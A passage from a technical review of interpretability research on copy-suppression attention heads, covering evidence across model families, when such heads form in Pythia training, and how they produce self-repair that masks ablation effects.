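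The November 2024 version of the paper reports copy-suppression heads in models "as large as Pythia-6B", presumably the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It also includes SoLU and GELU models, two groups of research models named after the activation functions in their feed-forward networks. The evidence for all these models is behavioural, and McDougall and colleagues state that they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

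Suppression might be weaker in Pythia because its models use separate matrices to embed and unembed tokens, rather than because of their size. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, all of which use one matrix for both. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes would help to separate the two explanations, because they all use separate matrices.

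### Anti-induction heads and shared behaviour

McDougall and colleagues found that the link between anti-induction and suppression in the IOI task extends beyond L10H7. Among heads from GPT-2, Pythia and other models that scored positively on both, the two scores were strongly correlated.

The correlation matters because the tasks look so different. An IOI sentence is ordinary English, so a head could find the correct name by using grammar or by checking which name appears only once, but neither method would help on random tokens. A head that matches repeated prefixes would do well on random tokens but would have little to match at the end of an IOI sentence. Copy suppression would produce high scores on both tasks because both lead the model to repeat an earlier token.

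The correlation alone does not prove that the heads share one algorithm. Some heads write larger vectors than others, which would tend to raise both scores together. Many of the heads in the plot also came from models in the same family, so they were not all independent examples. The evidence for a shared algorithm is strongest in GPT-2 small, where the weight analysis supports it separately.

A second analysis, which added Llama-2, compared heads' anti-induction scores with their web-text scores. No head clearly suppressed tokens on one measure while promoting them on the other. If the two behaviours were unrelated, one would expect at least a few such heads.

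Some heads, however, suppressed tokens on only one of the two measures, so "anti-induction" and "copy suppression" are not interchangeable names for them. A head that scores high only on random tokens might match prefixes, as Olsson and colleagues originally described. One that scores high only on web text might suppress only real words in context, or it might need signals that random text lacks.

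### Llama-2

In the same 2024 version, McDougall and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models. Their best candidates were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B, which scored highest on web text and random tokens together. Both are in late layers, like L10H7, but they affected logits much less than the strongest heads in the other models did. Other heads suppressed repeated tokens on web text but not on random sequences.

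On the IOI task, the heads' direct effects on the name were smaller still, and the heads did not separate into one group that raised the correct name and another that lowered it. McDougall and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 performs the task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly from the end of the sentence back to the correct name.

That may explain why Llama-2 lacks obvious name movers, but not fully why it lacks negative heads. A copy-suppression head should respond whenever the model is about to repeat a word, however the model arrived at that prediction. If Llama-2 already favours the correct name by layer 26, a general copy suppressor there should make that name less likely. Either the prediction forms too late for these heads to suppress it, or they respond only to some kinds of repetition.

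### What MAPS finds in six models

Elhelo and Geva's December 2024 results include suppression scores for GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models, although copy suppression was not the aim of their study. The table below shows how many heads passed the 15% threshold and the highest score of any head. Elhelo and Geva do not list the highest scores for Phi-2.

| Model | Total heads | Heads suppressing names | Highest score, names | Heads suppressing common words | Highest score, common words |
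|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 23 (1.9%) | 0.97 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 9 (0.9%) | – | 7 | – |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 9 (0.9%) | 0.96 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 7 (0.5%) | 1.00 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 3 (0.3%) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 8 (0.2%) | 0.66 | 2 | 0.18 |

All six models have heads whose weights suppress names. Pythia 12B has one head that, for every name on the list, suppresses that name more than any other token. This is consistent with the finding that suppression is weaker in Pythia, because MAPS ranks tokens and does not measure how far their logits fall.

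The scores for common words are not directly comparable with the higher figure of 84.70% for L10H7, which counts a token as suppressed if it is among the ten most suppressed. On web text, L10H7 suppressed the attended token more than any other in only about 36% of cases. The highest scores in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, which also count only the most suppressed token, are similar.

Llama 3.1 seems different. Even with the more lenient $k = 3$, no head in the 8B model reached the threshold for common words, although one suppressed 72% of names. The vocabulary could explain part of the gap. Elhelo and Geva list nine Llama tokens for "Hello", including capitalised forms and translations, compared with four in Pythia. A head that lowers all nine could easily leave the exact token outside the three it lowers most.

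The counts for Llama 3.1 may also overstate the number of independent examples. Elhelo and Geva found that heads sharing key and value matrices often perform the same relation or its suppressive version. Their ablation experiments removed only heads that promote a relation, so they did not test the effect of removing suppression heads.

### Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran McDougall and colleagues' tests on Mistral, Qwen, Gemma or Llama 3. Related evidence exists for all of these except Qwen.

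The closest evidence for copy-suppression heads in Llama comes from *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025). Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to lower the probability of answers it has already given. Yan and Jia analysed only cases where all three answers were correct.

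Yan and Jia found that both models first raise the logits of all the possible answers, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the logits of the earlier answers. To find the source of this effect, they took the part of each attention layer's output that came from particular tokens and converted it into logits. The part that came from the earlier answers lowered those same answers' logits.

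This closely resembles the three steps of copy suppression, but it does not establish the second, in which a head attends to a word because the model is about to repeat it. In a list, a head could attend to the earlier answers because they are items in the list. The analysis also adds up all the heads in a layer, so it does not show how many of them produce the effect.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined heads in Gemma 3 that help the model change its answer when a question contains a negation. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers replaced the outputs of five heads on the negated question with their outputs on the original one. This moved the gap between the two answers 21.4% of the way back to its value on the original question, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. One of the five, L31H13, lowers the original answer partly by reading the answer tokens in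 the prompt. Five heads chosen separately in Gemma 3 4B had a similar effect. Gemma therefore has heads that help lower a particular answer, but the study tested them on negation, not ordinary repetition.

### Why the heads look weaker in larger models

McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across more of them. This is plausible. Llama-2 7B has about seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so if the behaviour were split evenly, each head would have a much smaller effect. Heads that suppress tokens on web text but not on random sequences are also consistent with different heads handling different cases.

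The MAPS counts do not fit the simplest version of this idea, because Llama 3.1 70B has over four times as many heads as GPT-2 XL but only 8 that suppress names, compared with 23. Suppression could still be spread over many heads that each fall below the 15% threshold. A direct test would add up the suppression from all the heads in a model, then remove the weak suppressors together to see whether their combined effect matches that of the few strong heads in GPT-2. The published Llama-2 results cannot settle this because they are scores for individual heads.

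Another possibility is that larger models use a different mechanism. Yan and Jia found that feed-forward networks in Llama 3 and Mistral amplify the suppression that attention begins. If Llama-2 does the same, the heads could have small direct effects because later layers produce much of the suppression, and direct logit attribution would not count that part as the heads' effect.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) shows that a similar behaviour can arise without the step in which the GPT-2 head detects a prediction. In small transformers trained to sort lists, one head copies tokens while another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output. It seems instead to make small corrections to that output. A test based only on attention and output could not distinguish this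 head from one like L10H7.

The tests may also favour GPT-2. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the output along unembedding vectors, they found no other head as clean as L10H7, and they suspect that copy-suppression heads in larger models also use other directions. Elhelo and Geva passed embeddings through the first feed-forward network for five of their six models, but got better results without this step for Llama 3.1 70B.

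Larger models may also have less to suppress. The web-text score uses positions where the model's top prediction has already appeared in the text. A better model is more often correct when it predicts a repeated word, and lowering a correct prediction increases the loss. A weaker suppression head could therefore result from better copying in earlier layers.

For IOI, a different mechanism is the most likely explanation, because Llama-2's heads do not divide into the positive and negative groups seen in GPT-2 small. For ordinary text, the evidence does not clearly favour any of these explanations.

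## When and why negative heads form in training

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why training produces negative heads, all of which they call speculative. The heads might curb overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier layers, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token in models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix for embedding and unembedding. Researchers can test these ideas using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

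McDougall and colleagues also warn that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. L10H7's behavior in the trained GPT-2 small is therefore only indirect evidence of why the head formed.

### Curbing overconfidence

Negative heads may form because making very confident predictions less confident can reduce the average loss. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model raises the probability of one of them from 0.95 to 0.99. The loss falls by 0.04 if that token is correct but rises by 1.61 if it is wrong, so the change lowers the average loss only if the token is correct more than about 97.5% of the time. If negative heads form for this reason, the wrong tokens they suppress should already have very high probabilities while the heads are forming.

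The evidence comes from two measurements on the finished model. One is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability over more tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of GPT-2 small's predictions with and without each head's direct output. Most heads lower entropy, but L10H7 raises it, as do L11H10 and L8H10 to a lesser extent.

The other measurement is calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a token a probability of 0.7, that token is correct 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues built a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always completely certain. By this score, most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, while L10H7 stands out for making it less overconfident.

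They also report that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident on average. This conflicts with the previous result, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. One of the two statements probably has the wrong sign. The entropy result suggests the error is in the statement about removal, since a head that spreads out probability normally makes a model less confident.

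Even if L10H7 improves calibration, that could be a side effect. A head that formed to suppress wrong repetitions would also remove some overconfident mistakes.

### Correcting naive copying

Most words become more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared there. Early layers could apply a crude rule that raises the logits of recent words, and a later head could then correct the rule's mistakes, such as predicting "love" after "All's fair in love and".

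Under this explanation, suppression would help even when the model isn't confident in the wrong word, such as when copying has raised the word's probability from 1% to only 5%. If the explanation is correct, negative heads should form at about the same time in training as other heads start copying.

### Cancelling the current token's self-prediction

In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 small, the current token's embedding contributes to the logits through the product $W_U W_E$. Each diagonal entry of this product is the dot product of a token's vector with itself, which is large and positive. The word "love" therefore raises the logit of "love" as the next word before any layer has acted, and this prediction is nearly always wrong.

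Negative heads might have formed to cancel this effect. If so, they should attend mostly to the current token early in training, before they start attending to previous tokens.

Tied embeddings do not seem to fully explain negative heads, since Pythia models also have them, even though their embedding and unembedding matrices are separate and nothing forces $W_U W_E$ to have a large diagonal. Tying may still make negative heads stronger, which would fit their greater strength in the GPT-2 models.

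L10H7 tends not to suppress function words such as "the", but this does not help to choose between the explanations. One occurrence of "the" is weak evidence about whether it will appear again, so copying it in early layers would do little to improve predictions. The short unembedding vector of "the" would also tend to produce both less confident predictions and a weaker self-prediction.

### When suppressing heads appear in Pythia

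Pythia is well suited to studying when and why negative heads form because EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used these checkpoints to follow the heads that support the IOI task in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy-suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though how quickly they formed and how strong they were varied between models.

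This fits the naive-copying explanation, but the range is too wide to show whether copying or suppression came first. The agreement across model sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same dataset.

Tigges and colleagues also found that these heads help Pythia with the IOI task by suppressing the repeated name, whereas those in GPT-2 small suppress the correct one. They explain that both names are already strongly predicted before these heads act, and the heads then suppress the more repeated one.

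### Performance below chance

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Copying Before Suppression*. Its main experiments use Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B on IOI sentences, such as the one in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" is the right answer. The researchers counted an answer as correct if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John", so guessing would score 50%. They varied which name came first so that a model could not find the answer from position alone.

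All three models started near 50% accuracy, fell well below it, and then became near-perfect. The lowest scores were 31.7% for the 160M model and 29.3% for the 410M model, both at step 2,000, and 36.3% for the 1B model at step 1,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so these low points came at roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens, within the period when Tigges and colleagues saw the relevant heads emerge.

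General performance did not get worse. The 160M model's loss on a fixed sample of its training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other 160M training runs that varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights, and its low point averaged 27.7%.

The dip concerns only the comparison between the two names. At its low point, the 160M model assigned the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. For almost 99% of the prompts, the model's top prediction was neither name.

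### Copying comes first

To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads whose removal helped the model at its low point. They chose 21 heads in the 160M model, 17 in the 410M and 22 in the 1B, then tested them on new names and sentences. Replacing each head's output at the final word with its average output on sentences where no name repeats improved the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 respectively.

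In the 160M model, this gain is about as large as the model's wrong preference, which averaged 0.75 on the main set of prompts. In the 410M model, the gain is less than half as large as the wrong preference, so these heads probably do not account for the whole dip there.

A further experiment tested whether the heads copy names or merely react to repetition. The researchers kept the sentence the same but replaced the information the chosen heads read at the first "John" with that for another name. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller changes. This is strong causal evidence that the heads carry the identity of the name from its first mention.

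The choice of heads also mattered in the 160M model, where the researchers compared the chosen heads with 200 other sets from the same layers, matched for attention and output. On the prompts used for this comparison, replacing the chosen heads improved the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any matched set improved it by at most 0.06. The contrast almost disappeared in a separately trained 160M model, where the best matched set came within 0.003 of the chosen one.

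Copying heads do not stay harmful. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that L4H6, one of the 21 heads in the 160M model, began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, near the low point, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

### Tracing the suppressing head

The researchers next looked for the head that most helps the fully trained model prefer the correct name. They replaced each head's output with its average over the test prompts and picked the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. This gave L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M and L11H0 in the 1B. All three attend to the repeated name at its second mention.

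They then followed the same heads back through earlier checkpoints. The table shows L8H9's attention to the second mention and its direct effect on the repeated name's logit, where a negative number means the head lowers it.

| Training step | Attention to second mention | Direct output on repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
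| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9's attention to the repeated name was almost zero at step 2,000 but made up most of its attention at step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover. Its output kept growing long after that. The 410M model's head similarly rose in attention from 0.062 to 0.722 between the same steps, although its output was still only −0.246. The study measured the 1B model only at the low point and the end, so the speed of the change is unknown.

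These measurements show that the head became active around the time of the recovery, but not that the recovery depended on it.

### Causal tests of suppression

Two experiments tested what the suppressing heads contribute. In one, the researchers copied a head's weights from the finished model into the same head at the low point and left everything else unchanged. In the other, they removed the head from the finished model by replacing its output with its average output. The table shows the resulting logit differences, which are positive when the model prefers the correct name.

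| Model | Low point | Low point with finished head | Finished model | Finished model without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 1.13 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

Transplanting a single head reversed each model's average preference. It closed 35% of the gap between the low point and the finished model at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Transplanting eight random heads together closed at most 11% in any model, so adding well-trained weights does not by itself explain the benefit.

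In the 160M model, multiplying the head's output at the low point by 16 raised the logit difference only from −0.75 to −0.54. Later training therefore changed where the head reads or what it writes, as well as how strongly it writes.

The removal results are less surprising, because the researchers had selected each head for having the largest removal effect. They also show that other components matter. The finished 160M model still preferred the correct name in 78% of cases without L8H9, and the larger models did so in at least 90% without their selected heads.

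Neither experiment measures how much of the recovery around step 3,000 depended on L8H9. The best causal evidence on the order of events comes from the separately trained 160M model, which has more frequent checkpoints. In that model, the researchers applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads throughout training. The copying group was reliably harmful by step 1,800, but the suppressing group was not reliably helpful until step 6,000.

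### Whether L8H9 performs copy suppression

L8H9 and L10H7 have opposite effects on the IOI task but could still share a mechanism. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of whichever repeated token earlier layers predict, which could be the correct name in one model and the wrong name in another.

On these prompts, L8H9 clearly writes against the name it attends to. Earlier layers plausibly predict that name, since 12 of the 21 copying heads are in layers before L8H9, which could therefore read their output. But there is no evidence yet that L8H9 attends to the name because the model is about to predict it.

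The head could instead be responding to the repetition itself. When the researchers replaced the first feed-forward network's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost all of this influence reached the head indirectly, through components that the researchers did not identify. These components might carry either a prediction of the name or a signal that the name has occurred before.

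L8H9's attention pattern also casts doubt on whether it compares the predicted name with earlier tokens. Such a head should match both mentions of "John", but L8H9 gives 93% of its attention to the second. Pythia's rotary embeddings might favour the nearer mention. The pattern would also fit a head that attends to names marked as repeats.

McDougall and colleagues tested L10H7 by removing the name movers' prediction and checking where the head then attended. The equivalent test for L8H9 would remove the copying heads' output. *Copying Before Suppression* reports neither that test nor any measurement of L8H9 on ordinary text or across the vocabulary. L8H9 resembles a copy-suppression head, but the evidence does not establish that it is one.

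The selection method is another limit, because it picks only the head that most helps the model choose the correct name. It would never pick a head that lowers the correct name's logit, as L10H7 does on this task in GPT-2 small, so the study doesn't show when such heads form in training.

### Other sizes and model families

The researchers ran simpler experiments on other models. Most of these experiments changed the information about the repeated name without altering individual heads. In the table, a positive number means the change moved the model towards the correct name.

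| Model | What the researchers replaced | Effect early in training | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 1.4B (five sizes) | Output of first feed-forward network | +0.15 to +1.81 | Not reported |
| Pythia 2.8B | Second mention of the name in the prompt | +0.46 | −4.08 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Residual stream at second mention | +0.84 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 12B | Residual stream at second mention | +0.43 | −3.96 |
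| Two Stanford GPT-2 models | Output of first feed-forward network | +1.12 and +1.47 | −4.08 and −4.61 |
| Two Stanford GPT-2 models | Output of the later suppressing head | About 0 in both | −1.93 and −1.51 |
| OLMo-1B | Residual stream at second mention | +0.04 | −5.14 |

Information about the repetition hurt every model early in training. The same information had become essential wherever the researchers repeated the test at the end of training. This is good evidence of a reversal in three model families, but it does not show that a suppressing head causes it in each. Effect sizes cannot be compared between rows that use different interventions.

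Only the GPT-2 experiments followed individual heads, L10H10 in one model and L10H7 in the other. Neither head had any effect at step 1,500, but both did by the end of training. The reported evidence that they suppress is that the logit difference dropped when the researchers replaced them, but replacing a head that raises the correct name could also cause that drop.

A similar sequence appeared in another task, in which the model read two facts, such as the capitals of two countries, and then had to repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000, then rose to 92% by the end of training. A head that lowers the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect at step 3,000, but removing it at the end of training reduced the model's preference for the correct answer from 1.97 logits to 0.64.

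### Which explanation fits the timing

Harmful copying followed by suppression is roughly what the naive-copying explanation predicts, but the order does not prove that copying caused suppression. Two small models that the researchers trained on ordinary web text also came to prefer the repeated name. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention helped at 64 of 65 checkpoints in one model and at all 46 in the other. Neither model later developed a strong preference for the correct name, so harmful repetition can persist for a long time without effective correction.

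The order might instead come from the training data. The researchers trained tiny two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols, where the right answer was usually to copy the last symbol. In the 2% to 10% of sequences where the last symbol repeated the first, the right answer was the middle one. Performance on these exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to create a dip, although this experiment did not look for suppressing heads.

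The overconfidence explanation fits the Pythia results less well. L8H9 began to suppress the repeated name soon after a point in training when the name's average probability was only 2.4%, far below the range where extra confidence stops reducing the loss. However, IOI sentences are a narrow sample, and the head may have formed in response to other text. A better test would be to examine the passages on which a newly forming head helps most, as McDougall and colleagues proposed.

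Tied embeddings cannot be the cause of Pythia's suppressing heads, because Pythia has separate input and output embedding matrices. The Stanford GPT-2 models have tied embeddings, but the checkpoint experiments on them did not test the main prediction of the tied-embedding explanation, that heads that later became suppressing heads first attended to the current token. Separating the effect of copying from that of the data would require delaying or preventing copying during training and checking whether suppression still develops.

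## How negative heads hide the effect of removing other heads

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often partly make up for the loss by changing their output, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, because removing a component can have little effect even if that component contributed a lot.

Copy-suppression heads cause self-repair as a side effect of suppressing copied tokens. If an earlier head stops copying a name, the model predicts that name less strongly, so the copy-suppression head suppresses it less. The invented numbers below show how this could affect the logit of "Mary" in an IOI sentence.

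| Contribution to the logit of "Mary" (invented) | Name mover intact | Name mover removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +3.0 | 0 |
| Other components | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The name mover contributes 3 logits, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.8. Self-repair accounts for the other 1.2. The negative head lowers the logit of "Mary" with or without the name mover, so it has not replaced the name mover in raising that logit.

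### Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small

McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on the IOI task. They ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head and feed-forward network directly contributed to the logit difference before and after. If component $c$ contributed $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all later components. A head that goes from −2 to −1 therefore counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 1.

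L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because these heads stop favouring the correct name once they no longer receive the name movers' output. The 39% is a share of the net change, so it also depends on how much other components moved in the opposite direction.

The experiment probably removed only L9H6 and L9H9. The paper's text refers to all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the third, L10H0, appears among the heads that respond to the removal.

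### Backup heads

Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers work but promote the correct name once they are gone. Both types of head increase the logit difference after the ablation, but for opposite reasons:

| | While name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Attends less, so suppresses less |
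| Backup head | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Attends more, so promotes more |

The weights support this contrast. McDougall and colleagues combined each name mover's OV matrix with the QK matrix of each later head, using 141 names. For each name, they ranked how strongly the later head would attend to it when the name mover was copying it. A rank of 1 means the head attends to the copied name more than to any other, and 141 means it attends to that name least.

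L10H7 and L11H10 had a median rank of 1 for both name movers in layer 9. The backup heads L10H2, L10H6, L10H10 and L11H2 had median ranks between 114 and 141. L11H9, which Wang and colleagues also classed as a backup head, fits this pattern less well, with median ranks of 39 and 106.

Backup heads probably do not exist only to replace removed heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that these heads sometimes copy names on more general text even when nothing has been removed. These heads also start copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

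### What the later heads respond to

Negative heads detect the name movers' prediction only partly through the correct name's unembedding vector, and backup heads seem to rely on that vector even less. When McDougall and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the name movers' contribution to the backup heads' queries, most backup heads' effect on the logit difference hardly changed. Adding more of that direction makes negative heads attend more to the correct name, but it did not consistently make backup heads attend less to the name.

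Backup heads must therefore respond mainly to something else that the name movers write. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it could be a signal that a task has already been done, so a later head does the task only if no earlier head has. They present this as speculation and acknowledge that it has a problem, because previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired this way.

### How L11H10 compensates for L10H7

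Negative heads can also hide each other's effects. L10H7 lowers the logit of a predicted word before layer 11, so L11H10 has less to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, L11H10 suppresses the word more.

This compensation accounts for about half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss. McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect. L11H10 should then have suppressed too much, because its input no longer reflected L10H7's suppression. The loss rose by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when they left the connection between the two heads intact. Unexpectedly, keeping that connection barely changed the KL divergence.

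### Self-repair in other models

Self-repair also occurs in much larger models and on other tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla while it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named person plays. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

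Late feed-forward networks behaved much like negative heads. They normally lowered the top answer's logit, and lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require training with parts of the model missing.

Rushing and Nanda extended these tests to individual heads and ordinary text. They studied three GPT-2 models, three Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters and Llama-7B. For most models they used a million tokens of text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

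$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

Each head's self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. In all seven models, removing many of the later-layer heads led to some repair, while removing early heads often made later components work worse. Because the averages cover cases where a head helps, they show little about the effect of removing a negative head.

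Repair was usually incomplete, and it varied between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect of the removed head, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

### The share due to normalisation

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or feed-forward network can respond. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The factor then falls to $S'$, which scales up everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

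$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the 2% change in scale reduces the drop in the logit from 0.50 to 0.21.

How often this happens depends on the type of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda used output from unrelated text, 98.75% when they used the average output, and 100% when they set the output to zero.

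Across the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. In places they call this 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The estimate is also rough, because it covers only the tokens where each head helped most and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without that limit, the averages ran into the thousands.

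### The share due to particular neurons

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons in the last feed-forward network that behave somewhat like negative heads. They lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less when an earlier head is removed.

A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. When the researchers removed L30H8 from Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

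The share of the total repair that these neurons explain is harder to determine, because about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly and many of these changes cancelled each other out. The few largest contributions can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Rushing and Nanda did not estimate the share due to negative heads in these models, so the 39% result applies to one task in one model.

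### Later tests

In the copy-suppression explanation, the negative head is active all along and simply has less to suppress after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. To test the idea, they changed an earlier component's signal in steps instead of removing it. A later component's contribution should then follow

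$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the earlier component no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it had favoured the right one. The constant "own" does not depend on the earlier component. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the later component opposes the earlier one. A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

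One experiment in GPT-2 small varied the signal from L9H6 and L9H9 on the IOI task. Seven of the ten later heads examined responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven were backup heads, which suggests that backup heads also respond gradually, rather than switching on only when the name movers are removed.

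L11H10 did not fit the pattern until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, which changed L11H10's slope from −0.07 to −0.27. When the name movers' signal weakens, L10H7 suppresses the name less, which partly offsets the change that reaches L11H10. This is further evidence that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

They ran a similar test on true-or-false questions in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons or parts of a head's output, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The results support a gradual response but not an exactly linear one, since a slightly curved line predicted intermediate steps better than a straight one.

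Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in these four models. This does not contradict the estimate of about 30%, because they reversed the signal of one or two neurons, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a broader kind of opposition in intact models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and adjusts the strength of this correction to the previous layer's output. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction.

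They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where the evidence for copy suppression is strongest, so the two mechanisms are probably distinct. Many model families clearly have components that counteract earlier ones, but neither 2026 study shows that copy-suppression heads exist in many families.

### Consequences for finding important heads

A head can be important even if ablating it has little effect. Researchers can detect repair by comparing this effect with the head's direct contribution, or by repeating the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation factor fixed.

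They think self-repair is a limited problem for finding the main heads in a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline heads, and for claims about exactly how much a head contributes.

A search that keeps only helpful heads, like the one in *Copying Before Suppression*, would also miss negative heads, such as L10H7 on the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues warn that explanations based on such searches are unfaithful to the model. Searching for large effects in either direction would help, but removing L10H7 alone could still understate its role because L11H10 compensates. Removing both heads together would be a better test.

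Self-repair also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose a type of copying head contributes equally in GPT-2 and Llama-2, but GPT-2 has stronger negative heads that offset more of the effect of removing it. The copying head would then look less important in GPT-2. Studies that mask retrieval heads could have the same problem, so differences in ablation effects between model families may partly reflect differences in self-repair.

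## How retrieval heads were defined and found in four model families

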